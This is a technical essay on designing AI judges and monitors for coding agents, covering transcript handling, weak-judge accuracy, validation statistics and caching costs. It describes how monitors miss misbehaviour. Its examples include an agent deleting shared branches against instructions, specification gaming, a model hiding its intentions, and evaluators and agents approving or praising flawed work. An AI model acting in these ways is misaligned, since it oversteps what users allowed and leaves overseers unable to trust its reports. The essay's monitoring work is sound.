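A developer can run two judges and investigate when either flags an action. The first reads the user's messages and the tool calls, so the agent's arguments can't sway it. The second also reads the reasoning and looks for signs of harmful intent. Anthropic describes judging actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Trębacz and colleagues also recommend monitoring the reasoning alongside their reviewer, because a model that hides its intentions may submit a request that looks harmless. If each judge misses 20% of harmful actions, the pair misses 4% if their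 misses are independent, but up to 20% if they miss the same ones. False alarms also add up, so if each judge flags 1% of harmless actions, the pair flags up to 2%.

### Long transcripts

A long run may contain more text than a judge can read reliably or the designer can afford to have it read. Song cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that models pay less attention to the middle of a long context, and Hong and colleagues (2025), who found that performance declined with length in 18 models. Those models are now old. Removing parts of the transcript by type, as auto mode does, leaves a shorter text that still covers the whole run. If that is still too long, the designer can give the judge a window, a summary or separate chunks.

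A window contains only the most recent part of the transcript. OpenAI describes sending Codex's reviewer the planned action and "recent context". In the 50-turn branch run, a window of ten turns holds about 20,000 tokens instead of 100,000. At turn 45, the window starts at turn 36, so the judge no longer sees the request from turn 1 or an instruction such as "leave the server alone" from turn 3. Keeping all the user's messages and applying the window only to the rest would prevent this and add few tokens, since users typically write far less than agents do.

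A summary covers the whole run but loses exact wording. "Removed stale branches" doesn't show whether the agent deleted them from the programmer's computer or from the server. If the agent writes the summary, the judge is also reading the agent's own account again. Anthropic warns of a related problem in Claude Code, where the judge finds the user's restrictions by rereading the transcript at each check. If the program shortens the conversation and drops the message that said "don't push", the judge can no longer enforce that restriction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed, because the program enforces such rules without relying on the conversation.

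Splitting a transcript into chunks lets a judge read every word, but not all at once. If the 50 turns are split into five chunks of ten, only 225 of the 1,225 pairs of turns, or 18%, are in the same chunk. An agent might write a script at turn 8 and run it at turn 31. The judge of the later chunk sees the command to run the file but not the file's contents. Auto mode's instructions require its judge to assess the contents of such a file, which it can do only if both steps are in its input. Overlapping chunks help when the steps are close together. For steps further apart, the program could include with each chunk a list of the files the agent has written and the permissions the user has given so far.

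No published study appears to compare the three methods on the same transcripts. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest case, though, because a judge can often recognise them without any history. The branch deletion is harder because the verdict depends on what the programmer wrote at turn 1.

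## Whether a cheaper, weaker model can judge a stronger one

Claude Haiku 4.5 costs a fifth as much per input token as Claude Opus 5, so a developer who wants to check everything an Opus agent does has a strong reason to use Haiku as the judge. Whether Haiku is good enough depends mostly on how much it has to work out for itself.

### When checking is easier than doing

Judging work can be easier than doing it, just as checking the prime factors of a large number is easier than finding them. A judge has this advantage when it can apply a rule, compare the work with a reference answer, or see the harm in the action itself. If the rule is to block the branch agent from deleting any shared branch the user did not name, the judge only has to compare the names in the command with those in the user's messages. A small model may manage this even if it could not do the agent's programming. But a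 judge that has to decide whether a patch fixes a subtle bug, with no tests to run, must solve much of the problem itself.

Small models do well on some simple judging tasks. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), several models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B, agreed closely with people on basic quality and security checks. Adding guidance such as worked examples to the judge's instructions helped most of the larger models but not most of the smaller ones.

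A judge's accuracy also depends on the ability of the model it grades. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. Judges accepted correct solutions more often when the problem was easy. How often they rejected wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty and depended more on which model had made the mistake, because stronger models' errors were harder to detect. A judge that works well now may therefore miss more errors after the developer upgrades the agent.

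A stronger judge doesn't always solve this. On problems of medium difficulty, models' ability to judge solutions rose steadily with their ability to solve problems. But when the model being judged was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, filtering answers with GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence for the pattern than for what any current judge can do.

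### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested what happens when a judge doesn't know the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the same answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

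κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | κ with no reference | κ with its own answer as reference | κ with an expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
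| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Comparisons within a row are the most reliable, because the questions stay the same and κ depends partly on how many answers are correct. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, an expert's reference raised κ from 0.16 to 0.81, an increase far larger than the margins of error of about 0.14. With such references, even Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

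The reference has to be correct, but a model can write it if a person then verifies it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, κ across the five judges was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Verified model answers therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that expert references gave over no reference. Skipping verification is risky, because when the researchers checked the GPT-4 references supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions, they found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

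Judges also sometimes ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the references with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and even strong judges often failed to grade by them. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges ignore a wrong reference and grade the answer correctly, but the same habit leads judges to reject a correct reference when it contradicts something false they have learned.

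### Newer models and long runs

An agent's run seldom comes with a reference answer, and the evidence may be spread over a hundred steps. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar computer tasks, then matched each recording with the other task's instruction, so that the run looks competent but does the wrong task. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person recorded draws, colours and exports a pentagon. The test has 1,373 items with a median of 121 steps.

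The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of valid runs accepted and the share of invalid runs rejected. A judge that always gives the same verdict therefore scores 50%.

| Judge | How it read the run | Valid runs accepted, hard set | Invalid runs rejected, hard set | Balanced accuracy, hard set | Balanced accuracy, simple set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Searched it with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
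| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Searched it with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Searched it with tools | 43.2% | 61.1% | 52.2% | 87.7% |

Haiku was useful on the simple set and close to guessing on the hard one. Qwen, a fairly small open model, beat Opus on balanced accuracy but accepted 38.5% of the invalid runs on the hard set, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. These two judges would be very different monitors despite their similar averages. The researchers collected eight verdicts on each item from each of three other models, and put the item in the hard set if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. Other models or another cut-off could have produced a different split. Because people made the recordings, the test doesn't show how a weak judge handles a strong agent's mistakes or attempts at persuasion.

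*AgentAbstain* (2026) also compares judges by price level, on 277 responses from agents that should sometimes have declined to act. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority 97.1% of the time, the open model GLM-5 94.2% and Haiku 4.5 87.7%. A majority vote of the three agreed 94.6% of the time, less often than GPT-5.4 alone.

### Monitoring for misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors, most of which cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Its 3,010 samples pair each misbehaving response with a harmless response to the same request. They cover safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, such as reasoning skewed towards a hint in the prompt; and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its task is set or scored.

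The monitors missed between under 10% and about 70% of misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the least. Requiring monitors to quote evidence reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because having to find evidence led them to read too much into harmless text.

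A developer might want to train a cheap monitor instead of paying for a capable one. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 153,581 labelled samples. None of the samples involved specification gaming, so the model's performance on that category was a test of whether the training carried over to misbehaviour it hadn't covered.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Insecure code: missed | Insecure code: false alarms | Gaming in code: missed | Gaming in code: false alarms |
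|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| Trained on insecure code only | 0% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
| Trained on all the data | 0% | 2% | 70% | 7% |

The trained monitors caught all the insecure code but missed more of the gaming than before, partly because they had become less likely to flag anything. The share of gaming caught minus the false alarm rate was 16 points before training, 8 after training on insecure code and 23 after training on everything. By this measure, the full training slightly improved the model's ability to tell gaming from honest work, even though it missed more gaming. A designer who relied on its yes-or-no verdicts would still miss 70% of the gaming, and a test on insecure code alone would not reveal this.

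### Faults that span several turns

A judge can detect some failures only by comparing turns. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of conversations about the same document, where the worse conversation has a flaw in one turn. The seven kinds of flaw include forgetting an instruction, contradicting an earlier answer and evading the question. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the kind of flaw, so lucky guesses rarely earn credit.

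Among 21 judges rated on the Elo scale, which chess also uses, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 1959 and gpt-oss-20b lowest at 762. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 1695 at $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of Gemini's price. The 264-point gap means that when Gemma has an even chance of judging a pair correctly, Gemini should be right about 82% of the time. Weak judges often defaulted to one diagnosis, and the weakest named evasion 41.6 percentage points more often than it occurred. This could badly mislead a designer who reads the judge's explanations to find out what is wrong with an agent.

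Better instructions did not make up for a weaker judge here either. The researchers rewrote the prompt in four ways to address Claude Opus 4.7's recurring mistakes, but none made it as good a judge as the older Opus 4.6.

The ratings have two limitations for monitoring. First, they depend on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge when it wrote and checked them, but fell to seventh when Opus 4.7 wrote them, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. Second, the order changed when judges scored conversations one at a time, as a monitor usually has to. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.81.

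### Validating a judge on the subject's own work

Benchmarks can narrow the choice of judge, but they can't measure its error rates on a particular agent. That requires people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts to label a sample of the agent's work. If a model monitors itself, testing it only on other models' outputs would also not reveal its leniency towards its own work. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which three annotators graded answers from each of the four frontier models under test. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with them on 90.1% to 93.4% of the answers, depending on the model.

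When bad cases are rare, a judge can agree with human labels almost every time and still miss every bad case. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) rechecked its judge after adding newer models to the study. On whether responses contained a faithful description, the judge matched the human labels in 102 of 105 cases. But it had called every response faithful, including the three that were inaccurate, so its recall for inaccurate responses and its κ were both zero.

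Planted test cases can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of a first-aid assistant, mixed 45 control answers with known acceptable scores into the real ones, including six with a dangerous instruction. All four judges scored every control correctly. On the real answers, any two judges gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time, though their scores were usually within a point of each other. Such controls can expose a broken judge, but they are weak evidence of its error rate on ordinary answers.

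Each error rate needs its own interval, based on the number of cases it was measured on. In one test in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed three of the 51 responses that human experts had failed. That is a rate of 5.9%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%.

Recall is the harder rate to measure when harm is rare, because a random sample contains few harmful actions. One solution is for people to label everything the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 300 of the branch agent's 10,000 actions, and people find that 103 of these were harmful. They then read 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged actions and find three more. This implies about 29 missed actions among all 9,700, so recall is about 103 ÷ 132, or 78%. Because the number of missed actions is estimated from only three cases, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 55%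 to 95%.

The direction of a judge's errors can matter more than a small difference in overall agreement. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) chose GPT-5.4, with a κ of 0.715, over Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 0.726. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed work almost as often as it wrongly failed it, while Gemini wrongly failed work about three times as often as it wrongly passed it. An answer on this benchmark passes only if it meets every item on a list, so errors in one direction add up. The designer of a risk monitor may instead prefer a judge that gives more false alarms but misses less.

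The designer should repeat the validation whenever the subject or judge changes, because either change can alter the error rates.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If a judge flags 3% of actions, the true rate of harmful actions could be much lower or somewhat higher. The flagged actions consist of the harmful ones it caught and the harmless ones it flagged by mistake. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, so:

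Flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

Flagged rate + specificity − 1 = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 80% recall and 98% specificity flags 3% of actions, the true rate of harmful actions is 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%, and more than half of the flagged actions are harmless. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

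The result becomes unstable when the flagged rate is close to the false positive rate, because the numerator is then a small difference between two uncertain numbers. The next table keeps the flagged rate at 3% and recall at 80%.

| Specificity | False positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 98% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 3% | 0% |
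| 96.5% | 3.5% | −0.7%, which is impossible |

Recall matters much less here. Changing it from 70% to 90% moves the estimate only from 1.5% to 1.1%.

Lee and colleagues also derive the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Let F be the flagged rate among n judged actions, T the corrected rate, S the specificity measured on m₀ harmless actions, and R the recall measured on m₁ harmful ones:

Variance of T ≈ [F(1 − F) ÷ n + (1 − T)² × S(1 − S) ÷ m₀ + T² × R(1 − R) ÷ m₁] ÷ (R + S − 1)²

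With 10,000 judged actions and human labels for 500 harmless and 100 harmful ones, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.9%. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so judging more actions would hardly narrow the interval. Labelling 5,000 harmless actions instead of 500 would narrow it to between 0.6% and 1.9%.

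A designer who only wants the overall rate may not need the judge. If people labelled 600 random actions, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 if they used 600 labels to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues also found direct labelling more precise than correcting any of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, though on an easier benchmark GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise. The earlier method, in which people read every flagged action and 1,000 of the others, gives a standard error of about 0.2 points for 1,300 labels, compared with about 0.3 for labelling 1,300 actions at random.

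The formula still works when harm becomes more or less common, provided the judge's recall and specificity stay the same, but these may change when the judge grades a different model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B grade biology answers from two models. The formula's denominator, which measures how well a judge separates good work from bad, was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 21.8 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

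Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but made the interval too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, did better. It takes the rate that people found in a labelled sample of the subject's work and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average verdict on new work and on that sample. The fraction is smaller for a worse judge, so a poor judge distorts the estimate less. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma 3 about 14 points ahead. It can also give a wrong estimate if harm is more common in the new work than in the labelled sample, a problem the older formula avoids.

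Fiedler recommends reporting whether a result is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from the same subject. A report on the branch agent would give the flagged rate of 3%, the corrected rate of 1.3% with its interval, and the judge's recall and specificity with their intervals.

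## What it costs to judge every turn

A judge that reads the branch agent's finished transcript once reads 100,000 tokens. If the agent deleted the shared branches at turn 12, the judge can't flag this until 38 turns later. Scoring each turn as it happens avoids the delay, but each score requires the earlier turns as context, so the judge reads the programmer's request 50 times.

### How re-reading adds up

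Let T be the number of turns and n the number of tokens each turn adds. After turn t, the transcript holds nt tokens, so a judge that reads all of it after every turn reads this many in total:

n + 2n + 3n + … + Tn = nT(T + 1) ÷ 2

If a judge rereads the transcript so far at every turn, it reads 2.55 million tokens over 50 turns of 2,000 tokens each, about 25 times as many as in a single reading of the full transcript. Doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the total.

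Caching removes most of this cost. At turn t, the judge reads n new tokens at the full price and n(t − 1) older ones at the cached price. If cached text costs a fraction c of the full price, the total, expressed in full-price input tokens, is:

Cost of a separate judge = nT + c × nT(T − 1) ÷ 2

When c is a tenth, the total is 100,000 + 245,000 = 345,000, about 3.5 times the cost of one reading. The discount applies only if new text is added at the end of the judge's prompt, with the instructions first, then the transcript in order, and any question about the latest turn last.

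A fork of the subject is cheaper still, because the subject's provider has already stored the conversation. Either the fork or the subject's next turn has to process the newest tokens at the full price, whichever comes first, and the other then reads them from the cache. Since the subject would have paid for those tokens anyway, each fork adds only one cached reading:

Cost of a fork = c × nT(T + 1) ÷ 2

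That is equivalent to 255,000 tokens at the subject's price. To get this saving, the designer has to store the prompt up to the end of the transcript, but not the scoring question after it. Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers choose where the stored part ends. Claude Code already makes such forks for another purpose. Anthropic explains that when a conversation grows too long, the program appends a request for a summary to an exact copy of it.

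The next table uses turns of 2,000 tokens and a cached price of one tenth.

| Turns | One reading at the end | Every turn, no cache | Every turn, separate judge with cache | Every turn, fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 420,000 | 78,000 | 42,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 2,550,000 | 345,000 | 255,000 |
| 200 | 400,000 | 40,200,000 | 4,380,000 | 4,020,000 |

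### The break-even price

The fork pays the subject's price and the separate judge pays its own. If r is the judge's input price divided by the subject's, the separate judge is cheaper when r times its cost is below the fork's cost. Dividing both sides by nT leaves:

r < [c(T + 1) ÷ 2] ÷ [1 + c(T − 1) ÷ 2]

If c is 0.1, then over 50 turns a judge costs the same as a fork when its price is about 0.74 times the subject's, and over five turns when it is about 0.25 times. A judge at half the subject's price therefore costs less than a fork over 50 turns but twice as much over five.

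Longer runs favour the separate judge. It has to read each token once at full price, which the fork avoids, but after that every re-reading costs the same fraction of full price for both, and re-readings make up most of the bill in a long run. As runs get longer, the break-even ratio of the judge's price to the subject's approaches 1, so any judge cheaper than the subject eventually costs less than the fork. The fork is also subject to self-attribution bias, however long the run is.

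Giving a separate judge less to read lowers its cost further. A fork carries the whole conversation, but a judge that reads only user messages and tool calls may need a fifth of the text. In that case its cost also falls to a fifth, and the break-even price for a 50-turn conversation rises from 0.74 to 3.7 times the subject's price. Below that price, the judge costs less than the fork.

A long rubric also favours the separate judge. The rubric comes first in the judge's prompt and stays in the cache. In a fork, the rubric comes after a transcript that keeps growing, so the provider charges full price for it at every turn. Over 50 turns, a 2,000-token rubric adds the equivalent of 11,800 tokens to the separate judge's bill and 100,000 to the fork's. The totals become 356,800 for the judge and 355,000 for the fork, and the break-even rises to about 1. The designer could reduce the fork's bill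 by putting the rubric at the start of the subject's conversation, but the subject would then see the grading criteria while it worked.

### What current prices change

Providers have been cutting the price of cached text, and they charge for storing it in different ways. Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI and Google listed these terms in late 2026:

| Provider | Reading cached text, as a share of the input price | Storing text | How long it lasts |
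|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 on the newest Fable and Mythos models | 1.25 or 2 times the input price | 5 minutes or 1 hour after the last use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on four GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | 1.25 or 2.5 times the input price | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| Google, Gemini | 0.1 | $0.50 to $4.50 per million tokens per hour at standard rates | Depends on how long the developer pays |

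A lower c helps the fork more than the separate judge, because all of the fork's reading is cached. At c = 0.05, the break-even for 50 turns falls from 0.74 to 0.57. Including the judge's 1.25-times charge for storing each new token lowers it further, to 0.52.

The prices of small models have fallen even faster. For a single reading, the separate judge is cheaper only if r is below c. Anthropic's warning about switching to Haiku held in April 2026 because Haiku then cost more than a tenth as much as Opus. Claude Haiku 5.5 now costs $0.10 per million input tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4, so r is 0.025, below Opus 5.5's c of 0.05. Reading the transcript at the end of the branch run costs 2 cents with a fork of Opus 5.5 and would cost 1 cent with Haiku 5.5. At OpenAI's September 2026 list prices, GPT-6 Luna cost a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra, so a single reading by Luna would also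 cost less than one by a fork of Astra.

The result for Haiku reverses if the prompt is slightly longer. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including the cached part. The transcript alone reaches that limit, so adding any instructions raises the price to about 5 cents. Other models also have higher rates for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's input and cache rates double above 272,000 tokens. Google doubles the input price of its third-generation Pro model above 200,000.

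The judge's output can cost more than its input. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the current Claude models, and caching doesn't make them cheaper. If an Opus 5.5 judge writes 500 tokens per verdict, including any reasoning, 50 verdicts cost 50 cents. If it reasons for 5,000 tokens each time, they cost $5, about five times as much as all its input. A designer can ask for less reasoning, but in a fork this may discard the cache because, according to Anthropic, each level of reasoning effort has its own cache on most Claude models. With an API key or a subscription, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and a few other recent models keep the cache when the effort changes.

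Caching reduces the cost of getting repeated verdicts from one judge. If three copies of a judge each read a finished 100,000-token transcript and vote, the first stores the text at 1.25 times the input price and the other two can read it at a tenth of that price, so together they cost as much as 145,000 input tokens instead of 300,000. This saving depends on the first copy starting before the others, because the cache is empty until the first request has filled it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code therefore delays all but the first of a group of similar agents for up to five seconds.

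### Judging less often

The designer can also call the judge every k turns. Each call reads k new turns at the full price and everything older at the cached price:

Cost of judging every k turns = nT + c × nT(T ÷ k − 1) ÷ 2

If a harmful action is equally likely at any turn, the judge sees it (k − 1) ÷ 2 turns late on average and k − 1 turns late at worst. For the branch run, with c at a tenth:

| Schedule | Judge calls | Cost in full-price tokens | Average delay | Longest delay |
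|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 50 | 345,000 | 0 turns | 0 turns |
| Every 2 turns | 25 | 220,000 | 0.5 turns | 1 turn |
| Every 5 turns | 10 | 145,000 | 2 turns | 4 turns |
| Every 10 turns | 5 | 120,000 | 4.5 turns | 9 turns |
| Once at the end | 1 | 100,000 | 24.5 turns | 49 turns |

Judging every fifth turn instead of every turn saves 200,000 tokens and adds two turns of delay. Switching from every fifth turn to a single reading saves only another 45,000 tokens and adds more than 22 further turns of delay.

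These figures assume that the cache survives from one call to the next. An agent that runs long software tests may take more than five minutes to finish five turns, and then the judge has to reread everything at full price. Ten uncached readings use 550,000 tokens, more than judging every one of the 50 turns would use with a working cache. Paying double to store the text for an hour reduces the total to about 245,000. OpenAI stores it for at least 30 minutes by default, so the same schedule would cost about 170,000 there.

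A sliding window can also cost more than reading the whole transcript. If the judge reads only the last ten turns, then from turn 11 on the window starts at a different place each time, so the cached text no longer matches and each call is billed for all 20,000 tokens at the full rate. Over 50 turns, the window costs as much as about 829,000 full-price tokens, compared with 345,000 for the growing transcript. The window is cheaper only in runs of more than about 170 turns.

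Dropping old turns in batches avoids most of this. The designer can let the window grow to 20 turns, cut it back by ten and let it grow again. The total for the branch run is then about 279,000. Claude Code similarly removes old images several at a time so that the conversation needs reprocessing only once per batch.

The program can also choose which turns to judge based on the agent's actions. Suppose eight of the 50 turns, spread evenly, contain commands that change something outside the project folder, and the program calls the judge only for those. This uses about 130,000 tokens, less than judging every fifth turn, and the judge checks each of them without delay. However, the rule that selects the turns can miss dangerous actions. A list of dangerous commands will include the one that deletes branches, but not a harmless-looking script that deletes them when the agent runs it. A cheap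 model can select the turns instead of a fixed list.

The choice of model affects the dollar cost more than the schedule does. This table assumes 500 output tokens per verdict and a cache that never expires, and it leaves out the judge's instructions.

| Judge | Every turn | Every 5 turns | Once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork of the Opus 5.5 subject | $1.01 | $0.21 | $0.03 |
| Opus 5.5, fresh context | $1.49 | $0.69 | $0.41 |
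| Sonnet 5.5, fresh context | $0.75 | $0.35 | $0.21 |
| Haiku 5.5, fresh context | $0.05 | $0.02 | $0.01 |

If the agent writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn, its own run also costs about $1.50. Having the same model judge every turn in a fresh context doubles the bill, because the judge reads and writes about as much as the agent does. A budget of 50 cents would pay for one final reading by Opus, for Sonnet every two turns, or for Haiku at every turn with 45 cents left over. Opus is the better choice if the harm is subtle, while a more frequent judge is better if the harm grows with every turn it goes unnoticed.

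If each turn of delay costs roughly the same, the designer can work out how often to judge. Let A be the part of the cost of judging every turn that shrinks when the judge is called less often, namely the re-reading and the verdicts. Judging every k turns reduces it to about A ÷ k. Let p be the expected number of harmful actions per run that the judge would catch, and L the loss from each turn of delay, so that the expected loss from delay is pL(k − 1) ÷ 2. The sum of the two is smallest when:

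k = √(2A ÷ pL)

For Sonnet 5.5, A is about 50 cents. If one run in 100 contains such an action and each turn of delay costs $10, then pL is 10 cents and k is about 3.2, so the designer should judge every three turns. If such actions are ten times rarer, k rises to 10. The formula fails when all the damage happens at once, for example if the deleted branches held the only copy of somebody's work. A quick verdict after the deletion would help little, and the judge would have to stop the command before it ran.

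### Blocking an action or judging it afterwards

A blocking judge, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode or OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, gives its verdict while the agent waits. A judge that runs later can't prevent the action, but it can see the result. In the branch case, a blocking judge sees the delete command, while a later judge also sees which branches the server removed and whether the agent noticed its mistake and restored them.

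Blocking rules out some of the cheaper schedules. A judge that runs every five turns can't stop anything in the four turns between. A blocking judge also can't use batch processing, which returns results later and which Anthropic and Google offer at half price. With that discount, an Opus 5.5 reading at the end of the run would cost about 21 cents instead of 41. A blocking judge may instead need Anthropic's fast mode, which produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the standard price. A million input tokens on Opus 5.5 cost $8 in fast mode and $2 in a batch. According to Anthropic, fast mode also has a separate cache, so a fork in fast mode can't reuse what a subject running at standard speed has stored.

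Judging every turn also slows the run. If each verdict takes three seconds, checking all 50 turns adds two and a half minutes, and checking only the eight risky ones adds 24 seconds. Caching reduces this delay as well as the bill. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that it can cut the time before a model's first word by up to 80%. Newer OpenAI models also let a program load text into the cache without requesting a reply. The judge could therefore process the transcript while the agent is still choosing its next action, and then have only that action left to process.

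When a judge can block actions, its false alarms interrupt the work. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, with 50 checks per run and independent errors, about 18% of harmless runs would contain at least one wrongly blocked action. A judge with the same error rate that checked runs after they finished would not interrupt them, but would flag them for a person to review.

A program can combine immediate and batched judging. It can hold irreversible actions, such as deletions on a server, until one judge approves them, and let the agent keep editing local files while a second judge reviews the edits in batches. The designer then pays for immediate verdicts only where late ones would be useless.

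### Anthropic's builder and evaluator agents

Anthropic's engineering post on its generator and evaluator, published in March 2026, gives a rare account of what separate judging cost in a working system and how the schedule changed when a stronger model became available. The system builds whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. Its judge grades for quality and sends its findings back to the builder, so the system is an example of later judging.

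The engineer who built it had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no software test can determine whether the work is good, so he first tried a separate evaluator on web pages. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, took screenshots, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. Examples with detailed scores kept its judgements close to the engineer's and reduced drift between rounds. The generator revised its page 5 to 15 times, and a full run took up to four hours. Scores rose and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one.

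The version for whole applications had three agents. A planner expanded the prompt into a full specification. A generator built one feature at a time in stages called sprints, and assessed its own work before handing it over. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, checked the database and the program's interfaces, and graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below the threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what counted as finished. One agreement, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria.

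The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Its tests were also superficial and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He repeated this several times before its grading seemed reasonable to him. Even then, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features deep in the application. Separate judging also requires this labour, which price lists don't include.

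The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to the full system, both using Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked reasonable, but its games didn't work because the characters on screen didn't respond to any input. The full system cost over 20 times as much and produced a game he could play, though it had some rough physics and a wall he couldn't get past.

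The evaluator accounts for only part of that difference. The planner had turned the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation and an AI level designer, so the full system built a much larger application. The engineer ran each arrangement once on this request and judged the results himself, knowing which was which. He also didn't report what a single agent would have achieved with the planner's specification or with 20 times the budget. The comparison shows that the whole system can produce better work at a much higher price, but not how much of the improvement came from the judge.

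When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed one component at a time to see which were still needed. The new model could build for more than two hours without sprints, so he dropped them and ran the evaluator at the end instead of after every sprint. He kept the planner because the generator built applications with fewer features without it. A music production program made this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as users being unable to drag clips along the timeline and instruments having no controls. After the generator had responded, a second round of feedback found that the record button captured no sound.

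Grading at the end meant fewer evaluations, but the token formulas for transcripts would not predict the saving well, because the agents exchanged files and the evaluator worked mainly from the running application. Much of the evaluator's cost probably came from operating a browser. Delaying evaluation also carries a different risk in this setting, since a fault in the second of ten sprints can spread into the next eight if nobody checks the work until the end. A stronger builder makes fewer such faults.

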